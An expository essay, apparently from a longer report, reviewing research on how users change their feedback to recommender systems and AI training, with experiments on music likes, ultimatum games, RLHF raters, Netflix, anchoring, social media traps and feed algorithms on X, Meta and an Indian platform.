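Pressing a like button takes almost no effort, so it is not very surprising that people press it more when they think it matters. Skipping a song, by contrast, changes what the person hears. Participants who expected recommendations skipped more and spent less time on each song. Cen and colleagues think these participants were going through songs quickly to give the algorithm more to learn from, even though this meant spending less time on songs they enjoyed.

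People in experiments sometimes do what they think the experimenter wants. A participant told that the algorithm tracks likes might take this as a request to press the like button. Cen and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that this explains their results. Each participant saw only one description of the study's purpose, and it did not reveal how the algorithm worked, so participants would have found it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Participants also changed behaviour that nobody had mentioned. Those who heard about listening time gave fewer likes, and those who expected recommendations used the player's other controls more. The promise of recommendations also led to 5.6 more quick skips among people under 35 but only 1.3 more among older people, and a general wish to please would probably not vary with age in this way.

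The argument is convincing for the promise of recommendations but less so for the descriptions of the algorithm. A participant who hears that researchers care about listening time may infer that they care less about likes. Cen and colleagues also cite a change in how much listening time varied from song to song, but the change was not statistically significant after they corrected for multiple comparisons.

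Another result is harder to explain with the strategic model. If people adapt their behaviour to get better recommendations, the description of the algorithm should matter most to those who expect recommendations, but the researchers found no clear difference of this kind. They suggest that people may bring habits from the platforms they normally use, though a wish to be helpful could produce the same pattern. The motive may not matter much to an engineer who fits a model to likes. Whatever the motive, a sentence or two of instructions led one group of listeners to give nearly twice as much explicit feedback as a comparable group that heard songs from the same collection.

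### What people do on real platforms

After the experiment, Cen and colleagues asked participants whether they ever try to "talk" to an algorithm or hide things from it. About 47 per cent described clearly strategic behaviour, 28 per cent did not, and the other answers were ambiguous. One participant gave a thumbs-up to a song they hated in order to hear more punk. Others did not rate songs they enjoyed, kept separate accounts or used private browsing.

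These percentages are imprecise. The researchers had ChatGPT classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the share it counted as strategic had a standard deviation of 19 percentage points across them. The question also gave examples of strategic behaviour, which may have prompted people to recall some. But an earlier survey had a similar result. *Recommending to Strategic Users* (Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata, 2023) reports a survey about TikTok use, with participants recruited through an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Nearly 60 per cent said they chose what to watch or like in order to influence their feed.

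*Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023), by contrast, predicts that users will mostly not be strategic, because few have the patience or knowledge to plan ahead. It predicts that when they do act strategically, it will mainly be to support creators they like. The surveys don't really refute this. They count people who ever try to steer an algorithm, and someone who does so once a week may still make thousands of ordinary clicks. None of these studies measured what share of clicks on a real platform is strategic.

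Even a modest share could mislead a company that is testing a new algorithm. Engineers usually take a rise in likes as a sign that people prefer the new recommendations. Cen and colleagues point out that users may instead like the recommendations less and press the like button more often to correct them.

### Who loses when users act strategically

Haupt and colleagues show that strategic feedback can do harm even if the platform wants exactly what its users want, though it could in principle help everyone by telling the platform what users want to see. In their model, a platform observes what new users consume during a learning period and then recommends one type of content to each of them. Users know how the platform will interpret their behaviour. An item is worth 1 to a user who likes it, −1 to a user who dislikes it, and 0 to a user who skips it.

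Their main example has a majority and a minority who share some tastes. The figures below use one of the values the example allows.

| Share of items that each group likes | Majority content | Mainstream content | Minority content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority users | 100% | 90% | 0% |
| Minority users | 0% | 90% | 90% |

If the platform takes behaviour at face value, majority users can consume what they like. Minority users would enjoy 90 per cent of mainstream content, but they have a reason to skip all of it, because if they watch some, the platform may classify them as majority users and send them content they never like. By skipping mainstream content, they lose at least half the enjoyment they could have had in the learning period.

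Haupt and colleagues also have minority users consume every item of minority content, including items they dislike. The users seem to gain nothing from this in the example, because the platform's rule already identifies anyone who avoids the other two types. But some TikTok users in the survey did report such behaviour. One made a point of watching videos from the "correct" category to the end even when they were not interesting.

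Minority users harm their own group when they avoid mainstream content. The platform infers that their tastes are narrower than they are, and becomes more likely to misclassify a minority user who watches a mainstream video. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two groups, each member would be at least as well off if everyone else in the group behaved honestly, but no individual can bring this about alone. A platform that showed mainstream content to everyone would please each user 90 per cent of the time and give nobody a reason to pretend, though it would need to know the population's tastes in advance.

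These results assume that users know the platform's rule and respond to it perfectly. Real users rely on guesses, so the model is better evidence about who is likely to lose than about how much they lose. Haupt and colleagues suggest several remedies, including a promise to ignore views of mainstream content and more reliance on explicit signals such as likes, which users can send without giving up anything they want to watch. The music experiment gives some reason for doubt about likes. One participant gave an insincere thumbs-up to a hated song, which is easy to do when the signal requires no sacrifice.

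### Choices made to teach an AI

People may also change their feedback because they care how an AI system will behave towards others. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, studied this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the other rejects the proposal, neither gets anything. Someone who cared only about money would accept any positive offer, but people often reject low ones.

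*Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (Washington University in St. Louis, 2024) reports five experiments with roughly 200 to 300 participants each. The researchers told some participants that their decisions would train an AI to propose splits of money. These participants were more likely than others to reject unfair offers, whether or not they could benefit from the training.

An earlier conference paper, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2023), describes two such experiments in more detail. Participants responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, with offers from $1 to $6. In the first experiment, with 217 recruits, one group expected to train an AI that they would face in a later session. This group rejected offers of $1 to $3 more often than the control group did. They may have done so to get better offers for themselves later, so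 the second experiment, with 339 recruits, added a group who knew that only other people would face the AI. This added group rejected low offers about as often as those who were training the AI for themselves.

Judging by the reported statistics, the groups differed by roughly a third of a standard deviation in the first experiment and by about two thirds in the second. However, participants gave up very little money by rejecting an offer, because they received only 5 per cent of their winnings from one randomly chosen round. Rejecting a $3 offer cost 15 cents if that round was chosen, or 0.6 cents on average. Treiman and colleagues acknowledge that people might be less generous if more money were at stake.

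Neither group's behaviour is obviously the right training data. The same participant, with the same attitude to money and fairness, could accept $2 when nobody is learning from her and reject it when she is training an AI. Her acceptance shows what she will settle for, and her rejection may show what she thinks people should be offered. A developer who wants to predict which offers people will accept needs the first kind of answer, while one who wants an AI to make fair offers may prefer the second.

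In the 2024 experiments, the researchers also invited participants to play again and told them that their answers would no longer train an AI. Those who had previously trained one still behaved differently, which Treiman and colleagues interpret as a new habit. In terms of the feedback rule, a change in beliefs had led to new habits, which remained after the beliefs were reversed. A company that stops learning from people's behaviour may therefore be unable to recover their earlier behaviour.

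The motive is less certain than the change in behaviour, because the researchers did not ask participants why they rejected offers. Kool told Washington University in St. Louis that people may not have been thinking about future consequences at all, and that the experiment may have brought out a natural tendency to reject unfair offers.

### Training raters and changing the question

Feedback can also depend on how someone asks for it. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, the researchers set what participants were supposed to want by teaching them the scoring rules of a simple delivery game. A vehicle loses one point for each move, gains one for each coin and gains 50 for reaching its destination. Participants then compared pairs of short routes.

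There are at least two reasonable ways to judge such routes. Suppose one vehicle makes three moves away from the destination and collects two coins, for a total of −1. Another makes three moves towards the destination and collects nothing, for a total of −3. The first has more points so far, but it is now six moves further from the destination, so it will finish four points behind if both go straight there. A person who adds up the points will choose the first route, and a person who judges the quality of the decisions will choose the second, although both people want the highest final score.

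The researchers could push people towards either way of judging. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each group, they displayed one of the two measures beside each route without telling people to use it. Choices moved towards the displayed measure. In another, with ten people in each group, they taught participants to calculate one of the measures, and choices again moved towards that measure. The effect carried over to a different game for people taught to add up points, but not for those taught the harder calculation. The researchers suspect that learning the harder method and then a new game tired people out.

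Changing only the wording of the question affected choices less consistently than training in the same game did.

Getting people to answer the way a formula assumes they will did not always produce a better reward model. People who learned to add up points did so more consistently, but the rewards learned from their choices produced comparatively poor behaviour in the game. A company could therefore train its raters to agree with one another and with its statistical model, yet learn less about what the raters want.

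### Paid raters and chatbot users

None of these experiments tested paid raters who compare a chatbot's answers, or people who use a chatbot in daily life. The evidence from the delivery game applies most directly to paid raters, since they also work from instructions and a set question. But the two ways of judging routes differ only when a choice unfolds over several steps, and most RLHF for chatbots compares single responses, where the difference largely disappears. Instructions may still change other judgments, such as how raters weigh accuracy against friendliness, but the experiment did not test this.

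Even paid raters with no personal stake in a chatbot may give strategic feedback, since participants in the ultimatum game changed their choices when they were training an AI that only other people would meet. The effect is probably strongest when raters have opinions about how an AI should behave, such as on political or moral questions, and weak when they are checking whether code runs.

Unlike the participants in these experiments, paid raters always know they are training an AI. Any effect of this knowledge is present in all their data, so developers will not see it as a sudden change. It becomes a problem when developers use the scores to predict what people want in private, when they are not trying to teach anything.

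Ordinary chatbot users seem less likely than TikTok users to act strategically. On TikTok, a person can watch a video to the end and soon see more like it, which makes it easy to form a theory about the algorithm. Someone who gives a chatbot's answer a thumbs-down usually sees no consequence and may not know what the company does with the rating. This would change if a chatbot visibly adapted to each user's ratings. The music experiment suggests that a company could also change how people rate answers by telling them how it uses their ratings, without changing the chatbot.

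## How new options, information and other people's choices change what people choose

A person who never thinks about what a system will do with her clicks can still choose differently when the system changes. She may see films that the old system never showed her, learn something about a film she had ignored, or find that her friends have left the site. Although her tastes are the same, a model fitted to her old choices may mispredict the new ones.

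### Choices among what the system showed

A recommender's log covers only items that people saw, which neither the system nor its users pick at random. *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) describes an imaginary site where horror fans give every horror film five stars and every romance one star, while romance fans do the reverse. People mostly watch and rate films they like, so the log contains few one-star ratings. An engineer who tests a model against this log will hardly notice if the model wrongly predicts that horror fans love romances.

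To see how much this matters, Schnabel and colleagues took a set of film ratings for which they knew all the true values and revealed about 5 per cent of them in a realistic pattern. They then tested models with deliberate mistakes.

| The model's mistake | True average error, in stars | Error estimated from the log | Error estimated after weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicts five stars for some one-star films | 0.102 | 0.011 | 0.102 |
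| Predicts five stars for some four-star films | 0.026 | 0.173 | 0.026 |

The plain log makes the worse model look far better than the other. The last column corrects for this with inverse propensity weighting, which gives more weight to observations that were less likely to enter the log.

Suppose 500 horror fans and 500 other people each visit a site once. The site shows a new horror film to 90 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others. Of those who see it on the page, 80 per cent of the fans and 10 per cent of the others watch it.

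| Visitors | Saw the film on the page | Watched it | Weight of each viewing | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 horror fans | 450 | 360 | 1/0.9 | 400 |
| 500 others | 50 | 5 | 1/0.1 | 50 |

In the raw log, 365 of 500 people watched the film, or 73 per cent. If the site had shown it to everyone, 450 of 1,000 would have watched, or 45 per cent, and the weighted total gives this figure. The engineer needs to know how likely the site was to show the film in each case, but does not need a model of anyone's tastes.

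Joachims, London and colleagues (2021), in *Recommendations as treatments*, give the general formula for n visits:

estimate = (1/n) Σ [π_new(a | x) / π_old(a | x)] r.

Here x describes the visitor and the situation, a is the item she saw, and r is her response, such as 1 if she watched and 0 if she didn't. The two πs are the probabilities that the new and old systems would show her that item. When the old probability is small, the weight is large and the estimate becomes noisy. In the example, two more viewings among the 50 non-fans would raise the estimate by two percentage points. Engineers can cap the weights to reduce the noise, but this brings back some of the bias.

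The formula also assumes exogeneity, which here means that a horror fan responds to the film in the same way whichever system shows it to her. Weighting therefore would not help with the listener who stops pressing the like button. Joachims and colleagues acknowledge that users may adapt to a new system, and that finding out how they adapt can be prohibitively expensive even with live trials.

### Items the old system never showed

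Weighting fails if the old system never showed the film to non-fans. The log then has no viewings by non-fans to weight, so the estimate is 40 per cent whether 10 per cent or 90 per cent of non-fans would have watched the film.

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, prove that this error remains even with unlimited data. It equals the part of the new system's average score that comes from items the old system never showed. In one of their examples, outcomes range from −1 (worst) to 0 (best), and a good system averages −0.1 while a bad one averages −0.7. Suppose the bad system picks never-shown items 60 per cent of the time and each would score −1. The estimate counts these items as 0, so the bad system also appears to average −0.1, and an engineer could choose it.

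Sachdeva and colleagues compare three remedies. Engineers can forbid the new system from showing anything the old one never showed, but this may rule out the best item for someone. They can fill the gaps with a model's predictions, but the results then depend on how accurate the model is. Or they can allow only systems that rarely pick unseen items, which worked particularly well in the researchers' tests. All three limit the damage, but none shows how people would respond to the items the old system never showed.

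### A structural model of Netflix

Another approach is to model how people choose, and to separate how much they like a title from the effect of having it recommended to them. Zielnicki, Aridor and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Personalized Recommendations*, did this for Netflix, using the viewing of about two million American users over 35 days in early 2025. In their model, a user each day watches one of roughly 7,000 titles or nothing. The value of a title to her is

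match with her tastes + bonus if Netflix recommends it + random shock.

The model infers her tastes from what she has watched. The bonus varies by title and by position on the home page. It covers two possible effects of a recommendation, making her aware of the title and persuading her that she would enjoy it.

Netflix recommends titles to people who were already likely to watch them, so simply comparing viewing with and without a recommendation would exaggerate the recommendation's effect. Netflix also builds random variation into its recommendations to learn about its users, and Zielnicki and colleagues used that variation instead. They then checked their model against a separate five-week experiment with eight groups of about a million users, in which Netflix showed each group more of some kinds of title and fewer of others. The model's predictions of how viewing would shift between titles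 had a correlation of 0.86 with the actual shifts.

They used the model to simulate replacing Netflix's recommender with simpler ones.

| Replacement | Change in the chance that a user watches anything on a given day | Change in how concentrated viewing is on a few titles |
|---|---|---|
| Random titles | −16% | −2.5% |
| The most popular titles for everyone | −12% | +42.5% |
| Matrix factorisation, a standard personalised method from about 2015 | −4% | +37.5% |

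The losses may be moderate partly because users could still search for titles and continue series they had already started.

The model also helps explain why people watch what Netflix recommends. People to whom Netflix recommends a title are much more likely to watch it than an average user who gets no recommendation. About 51 per cent of this difference would exist without recommendations, because Netflix picks people who like that kind of title. Another 42 per cent arises because recommendations have a larger effect on those people than on others. Only 7 per cent is the effect a recommendation would have on an average user.

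The bonus may itself change with the recommender, which would be a small-scale example of the Lucas critique. Zielnicki and colleagues note that the bonus includes users' trust in Netflix's suggestions, which would probably fall if the suggestions became random. The true losses would then be larger than the table shows. The experiment does little to rule this out, because it changed recommendations only about as much as Netflix's routine tests do, and users had little reason to lose trust.

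Demand for new titles is harder to predict. The main model infers a title's characteristics from who watches it, so it cannot predict demand for a title that nobody has watched. A second version uses descriptions of each title, based largely on labels that people assigned, and accounts for 65 per cent of the variation in the experimental results, compared with 73 per cent for the main model. Demand for new titles therefore seems fairly predictable if they resemble existing ones in ways that the labels capture.

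All but one of the researchers worked for Netflix and held a financial stake in it, and the other had been a paid contractor. They do not claim that more viewing makes users better off.

### What a recommendation tells people

The Netflix bonus combines the effects of noticing a title and learning that it might be good. Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, tried to separate the two in an experiment on MovieLens, a noncommercial site that recommends films but does not stream them. They followed about 1,000 users for six months.

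For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and sorted them into sets of three with nearly equal predictions. They then randomly assigned one film in each set to each of three conditions. The site could recommend the first film among its "top picks", could ask about the second in a survey, and did neither with the third. The survey showed the film's title and poster and asked how much the user expected to like it. It gave no predicted rating, so it made users think about a film without telling them that they were predicted to like it.

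The researchers measured viewing in two ways because MovieLens cannot track what people watch elsewhere. The stricter measure required evidence that the person had watched the film recently. The figures below are for sets in which the site recommended or asked about at least one film.

| | New ratings on the site | Stricter measure |
|---|---|---|
| Watched with neither survey nor recommendation | 1.2% | 1.2% |
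| Added by the survey alone | 1.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Added by being open to recommendation as well | 1.3 points | 1.8 points |

The effect of merely noticing a film is uncertain because the two measures differ about fivefold. But recommending a film had a further effect on both measures, even though the films in each set suited the user equally well.

Information probably explains part of this further effect. People were more likely to watch a film if they expected it to be good and felt sure of that. Recommendations also made them more likely to open the film's details page, by 4.5 percentage points from a base of 1.2%, whereas the survey had no such effect. The direct evidence on beliefs is weaker. On average, recommendations did not make people more certain about a film or bring their expectations closer to the site's prediction. Both changes appeared only among people who had been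 very unsure, and were small. The test may understate these changes, because Aridor and colleagues could measure later expectations only for films that people had not yet watched. Convenience may also explain part of the effect, since users could click on a recommended film but not on one in the survey.

A user who ignores a film in March and watches it in May may have learned more about it without her tastes changing. In that case, a model fitted to the March log would wrongly attribute her initial choice to a lack of interest when she only lacked information.

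### Ratings that move towards the prediction

Information from a system can also affect how people rate something after they have seen it. In *Recommender Systems, Consumer Preferences, and Anchoring Effects*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2011) showed 206 people the same episode of a little-known sitcom. The researchers told most participants that a recommender system had predicted their rating. The prediction was fake, set at random to either 1.5 or 4.5 stars out of 5. Some participants also heard that the system was in early development and that its prediction was tentative.

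In this experiment and two others, one of which used jokes, people's ratings moved towards the predictions, an effect psychologists call anchoring. *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (2013), the journal version of the research, reports that the effect grew in proportion to how far the researchers had shifted the prediction. The effect also depended on how reliable people thought the system was, so they were not simply repeating the last number they had seen.

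Suppose a viewer would give an episode 3 stars if she saw no prediction, and that her rating moves a third of the way towards any prediction she sees. She gives the episode 3.5 stars if the system predicts 4.5, and 2.5 if it predicts 1.5. Her ratings differ by a star although the episode and her tastes are the same. The system also appears more accurate than it is, because its error in each case looks like 1 star when it is really 1.5. If engineers train the next version on these ratings, it will partly learn the previous version's mistakes.

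It is less clear whether the viewer enjoyed the episode more or only rated it more highly. Someone unsure whether to give 3 or 4 stars may reasonably treat the predicted rating as a hint. The experiments collected ratings straight after viewing, so they are not evidence of a lasting change in taste. Experiments on social media feeds can test for that more directly.

Correcting the ratings afterwards is difficult. *De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* describes an algorithmic attempt as very problematic, probably because the effect of seeing a prediction varies so much between people and items. In *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases*, Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues found that showing the prediction graphically caused less bias than showing it as a number, but no display eliminated the bias. It seems simplest to collect ratings without showing a prediction, as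 the MovieLens survey did.

### Paying for everyone to quit

What other people do can also change how much a person values something. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) studied this in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* with more than 1,000 American college students. They asked TikTok and Instagram users how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, the researchers said they would draw a payment at random and offer it only to students whose answers implied they would accept it.

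They then repeated the question under different assumptions about other students at the same university. The table gives the average answers of current users.

| Situation | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| The student quits and others carry on | Must receive $55 | Must receive $47 |
| The student quits after all other participants have been asked to quit for money | Must receive $39 | Must receive $37 |
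| All participants quit, including the student | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In the formal model, u(1, X) is what a person gets from using the platform when a share X of other people use it, and u(0, X) is what she gets from not using it. The model sets u(0, 0), her position if nobody uses it, at zero. The payment she needs to quit alone is

u(1, X) − u(0, X).

The TikTok answers suggest that a product's popularity can hurt people who don't use it. Economists often assume it doesn't affect them, so that u(0, X), the value of not using a product that others use, is also zero. If using TikTok at its present popularity is worth −$24 to the average user, and quitting alone would leave them $55 worse off, then being without it while others have it is worth −$79. The average user is better off staying on TikTok than being the only one to quit, and better off still if nobody has it. Bursztyn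 and colleagues call this a product market trap.

Suppose two people would each demand $55 to quit TikTok alone, one because he gets that much value from the app and the other because she would mind being left out. A log of how often they open the app could not distinguish them, yet a ban on TikTok would leave him $55 worse off and her $24 better off. Her $55 valuation is correct for her own decision at the present level of adoption. It does not measure what the platform's existence is worth to her, and it would probably fall if many of her friends left.

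The third question was partly hypothetical, because the researchers promised to carry out the mass deactivation only if they could recruit two thirds of the students at a university. Participants in the Instagram study put the chance of this at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely gave even more negative valuations, so doubt probably did not cause the result. The result also does not seem to reflect a general dislike of technology, because students placed a positive value on the existence of navigation apps when asked the same questions about them.

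The size of the trap is less certain, particularly for Instagram, where the average payment is only $6. Estimates of how many people it affects also vary by measure. Judging by their willingness to pay, 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would be better off if everyone quit. But when asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users preferred a world without the platform (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). A four-week break on one campus differs from a world without the platform, which may explain part of the gap. College students may also care more than older people about what their friends are doing online.

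### Assistants that choose for people

An AI assistant that shortlists, summarises or makes choices for its user can change both her options and her information. If it narrows 300 hotels to three, its developer learns only which of the three she prefers. Weighting could in principle correct for this if the assistant varied its shortlists at random and recorded the probability of showing each one. But there are about 4.5 million ways to choose three hotels from 300, and Joachims and colleagues warn that simple weighting becomes impractical when systems recommend lists, because it would need unreasonable amounts of data and randomness. Written summaries are probably even harder to correct for, because an assistant may never write the same one twice.

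The user's response to a shortlist also depends on why she thinks the assistant chose those hotels. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (Feder, Horowitz and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a film that a streaming site labels as a 92 per cent match. One user takes this as a sign that she will like the film, while another suspects that someone has paid to promote it. Feder and colleagues show that if two users hold different beliefs about how such scores arise, predicting their choices can require different models once circumstances change, even if their past data are identical. An assistant that began to accept payment from hotels could run into this problem, because its old logs would record how people responded to recommendations they considered impartial, much as the Netflix model's bonus reflects the trust that users had in early 2025.

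If the assistant books a hotel without asking, the developer no longer observes the user choosing one, only whether she cancels and how she rates her stay. If the assistant has told her that she will love the hotel, the anchoring experiments suggest that her rating will be closer to that prediction, even without the persuasion that chatbots are capable of in conversation.

Widespread use of assistants could also create traps like the one on social media. Suppose an assistant can send out a hundred job applications a day. Once many applicants use it, employers receive so many applications that someone who writes her own has little chance of being noticed. She may then pay for the assistant while wishing that nobody had it. The developer could infer from her subscription that she prefers having the assistant to competing without it, but would be wrong to infer that it had made her better off.

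## What experiments on social media feeds show about lasting changes in users

A new system may change what people want, as well as their options, information or beliefs. The structural models that economists turned to after Lucas would then be unreliable too.

A log of clicks can't show that such a shift has happened. Researchers have to change the system for some users but not others, wait, and then measure something the system does not control, such as survey answers. Several teams have done this with social media feeds, mostly asking about politics. Political attitudes combine what people want with what they believe, so they are only an indirect guide to the tastes a recommender learns from clicks.

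Differences in design may explain why the experiments' results seem to conflict. One experiment changed people's feelings about their political opponents within a week, while another found no change in attitudes after three months. Some experiments switched an algorithm on, while others switched it off or filtered what it showed. They also differed in how small an effect they could detect.

### Switching X's algorithm on and off

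The experiment closest to a full change of regime took place on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. X offered two feeds. The "Following" feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. In the default "For you" feed, an algorithm added posts from other accounts and decided the order. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited active American users through a polling company, randomly assigned each of them to one of the two feeds and paid them to stay on it. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed a final survey. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

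Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24 per cent the chronological one, so the researchers could run two experiments at once. They compared chronological users who switched the algorithm on with those who left it off, and algorithmic users who switched it off with those who left it on.

| Measure | Effect of switching on | Effect of switching off |
|---|---|---|
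| Gives priority to issues that Republicans consider important | +4.7 points | +0.9 points |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 points | −1.0 points |
| Lacks a positive view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 points | −0.8 points |
| Index of all questions on policy and current events | +0.12 standard deviations | +0.02 standard deviations |
| Index of partisanship and hostility between parties | No change | No change |
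| Index of how much people use X | +0.14 standard deviations | −0.06 standard deviations |

Higher values on the index of policy and current events mean more conservative views. A rise of 0.12 standard deviations would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 55th percentile. The effects of switching on were all statistically significant except those on partisanship and hostility, while none of the effects of switching off were significant.

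The difference between the effects of switching on and switching off is unlikely to be chance. If switching off simply undid the effect of switching on, the index should have fallen by 0.12, but the reported figures imply a change between about −0.03 and +0.06. The estimate for switching off is also more precise, because it is based on some 3,800 people, compared with 1,200 for switching on. The effect of switching on could be as small as 0.04 or as large as 0.21.

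The direction of the shift probably reflects what X's algorithm selected in 2023. About 17 per cent of posts in the algorithmic feed were conservative, compared with 15 per cent in the chronological feed, while the share of liberal posts was only one point higher. The algorithmic feed also had fewer posts from news organisations (11 per cent, compared with 27) and more from political activists (27 per cent, compared with 22). Republicans and independents seem to account for the change in views, since Democrats' views hardly changed. Another platform's algorithm could have a different effect or none.

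### The accounts people go on following

Gauthier and colleagues think the effect lasts because people keep following accounts that the algorithm showed them. Among chronological users who shared their account names, 11.7 per cent of those who switched the algorithm on followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0 per cent of those who left it off. The increase was clearest for accounts of conservative activists. Switching the algorithm off did not change which kinds of account people followed.

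A chronological feed shows posts from the accounts a user follows, so the choice of accounts affects what the user sees even without the algorithm. At the end of the study, the researchers examined the chronological feeds of a small number of participants. The feeds of people who had switched the algorithm on contained about 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had not. There was no such difference before the experiment.

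Suppose a man switches from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one in July, sees posts by an activist he had never heard of, and follows her. If he switches back in September, her posts still appear in his feed. A researcher who studies only the September switch will find that his feed has lost some posts from accounts he doesn't follow and that his opinions have stayed the same. The researcher would be wrong to conclude that the algorithm never affected his opinions.

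The table shows what each kind of experiment would find under three assumptions.

| Influence of the algorithm on attitudes | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| None | No change | No change |
| Only while it is on | A shift | The same shift in reverse |
| Lasts after it is off | A shift | No change |

An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can rule out an influence that ends when the algorithm is switched off, but it can't distinguish a lasting influence from none. A company that tests a feature by removing it for a random group of users has the same problem. If the feature's effects persist, the company will find no difference and may decide that introducing the feature was harmless.

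The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two groups. The people who switched the algorithm on had previously chosen to avoid it, and they were somewhat older, better educated and more interested in news. Gauthier and colleagues still found the asymmetry after reweighting the groups to match on such characteristics. But they acknowledge that the groups may differ in ways they did not measure. A desire for control, for example, could make some people both avoid the algorithm and react more strongly to it. The experiment also did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for the same people, which would have tested persistence directly.

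Even if the explanation is right, the lasting change may be more in the list of accounts a user follows than in the user herself. In terms of the feedback rule, she has changed her own future options and information. If she unfollowed those accounts, her views might drift back, or she might by then hold them without seeing the accounts' posts. The experiment doesn't show which would happen. The difference matters for a model of her preferences because an engineer could add the list of followed accounts to the model, whereas a change in what she wants would alter the quantity that the model is supposed to hold fixed.

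### Three months without ranking on Facebook and Instagram

Before the X experiment, the best-known evidence came from a collaboration between academics and Meta during the 2020 American election. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not change significantly.

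Related experiments had similar results. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 Facebook users in which researchers cut content from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of eight measures of attitudes changed detectably. Princeton University's school of public affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023) reports that removing reshared posts from users' feeds for three months also had no detectable effect on beliefs or opinions.

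All of these experiments took away something that users were used to. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers in the X study, says in PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (2026) that earlier work had switched the algorithm off for users who may have been exposed to it for years. By 2020, a Facebook user's friends, groups and pages partly reflected Facebook's suggestions, and a chronological feed still draws on them.

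The X result makes it plausible, but doesn't show, that Facebook's algorithm had a lasting influence, because X is more political than Facebook and the two companies' algorithms are designed for different goals. The results do agree on hostility between parties, which neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off affected in the X experiment.

If followed accounts preserve the effect, people who leave a platform altogether should change more than people who only lose the algorithmic feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite two experiments in which researchers paid people to deactivate Facebook. In 2018, deactivation reduced political polarisation. In 2020, it appeared to reduce support for Trump, but the effect did not meet the threshold the researchers had set in advance. These results partly support the explanation, although leaving Facebook also changes how people spend their time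 and whom they talk to.

For part of the Meta experiment, the comparison group was also not using Facebook's normal algorithm. In *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out that Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its algorithm after the election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. A chronological feed might have compared differently with the normal algorithm.

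### Random posts in India

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment that changed users' feeds more drastically. It took place on an Indian video and image platform that resembles TikTok and has about 200 million users. Kalra calls the platform TipTop to protect its identity. From February 2023 until the end of the year, the platform showed about 2 million users posts picked at random from everything available in their language, while about 6 million kept their personalised feeds. Users did not know that they were in an experiment.

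The published results on behaviour cover 231,814 active users who read Hindi, during the first month. Kalra used a Google program to identify toxic posts, meaning rude or disrespectful ones that might drive people out of a discussion. Kalra was mainly interested in attacks on India's Muslim minority.

| Outcome in the first month | Change under random posts |
|---|---|
| Time on the platform | −35% |
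| Posts viewed | −14% |
| Toxic posts viewed | −27% |
| Toxic posts shared | −20% |
| Chance of sharing a toxic post once seen | +18% |

Toxic views fell by 27 per cent, but toxic shares fell by only 20 per cent because users became more likely to share the toxic posts they saw. An engineer predicting these effects from old logs might have assumed that this likelihood would stay constant, and so predicted a 27 per cent fall in shares. This is close to Lucas's original problem, and it doesn't require any change in taste. Kalra attributes the higher rate of sharing to people seeking out the content they like when the feed stops supplying it. Users did search more, but posts found this way were far too rare to account for the result. Many people use TipTop to find things to forward on WhatsApp, so they may look for a certain amount of such material and be less choosy when there is less of it.

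The effects differed greatly between users. The fifth of users who had seen the most toxic content before the experiment saw 49 per cent less of it, shared 34 per cent fewer toxic posts and reported spending more time on other platforms. The fifth who had seen the least saw toxic posts rise from about 10 a month to 13, because random selection moved everyone towards the average, but they did not share more toxic posts.

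Kalra also surveyed over 8,000 users, mostly by telephone after the experiment had ended, and found no difference in political attitudes between the groups. The survey was precise enough to rule out differences of 5 percentage points, a fairly weak bound given that one of the effects on X was 4.7 points. A small effect might also have faded by then, since users were no longer receiving random posts.

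TipTop users rarely follow one another, so followed accounts can't explain why their attitudes stayed the same. The personalised feed may have had little influence on their attitudes, or it may have already changed those attitudes in a lasting way. Users may also have replaced some of the missing content on other platforms.

### What an elasticity of 0.16 measures

To estimate how much the feed influences sharing, Kalra built a structural model. Let q be the share of toxic posts in a user's feed, p the share that she would choose according to her own taste, and s the toxic share of the posts she passes on. The model says that

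s = q^θ × p^(1−θ).

Here θ is the weight she gives to what the feed shows her. In the model, the feed influences her because she takes it as a sign of what people like her consider acceptable. If θ is 0, she ignores the feed, and if θ is 1, the toxic share of what she passes on matches that of her feed.

Kalra estimated θ at 0.16, which means a 1 per cent fall in the toxic share of a feed lowers the toxic share of what people pass on by only 0.16 per cent. Kalra raised the estimate from an initial 0.10 to correct for measurement error, because the posts a person sees in one month are a noisy measure of her usual exposure.

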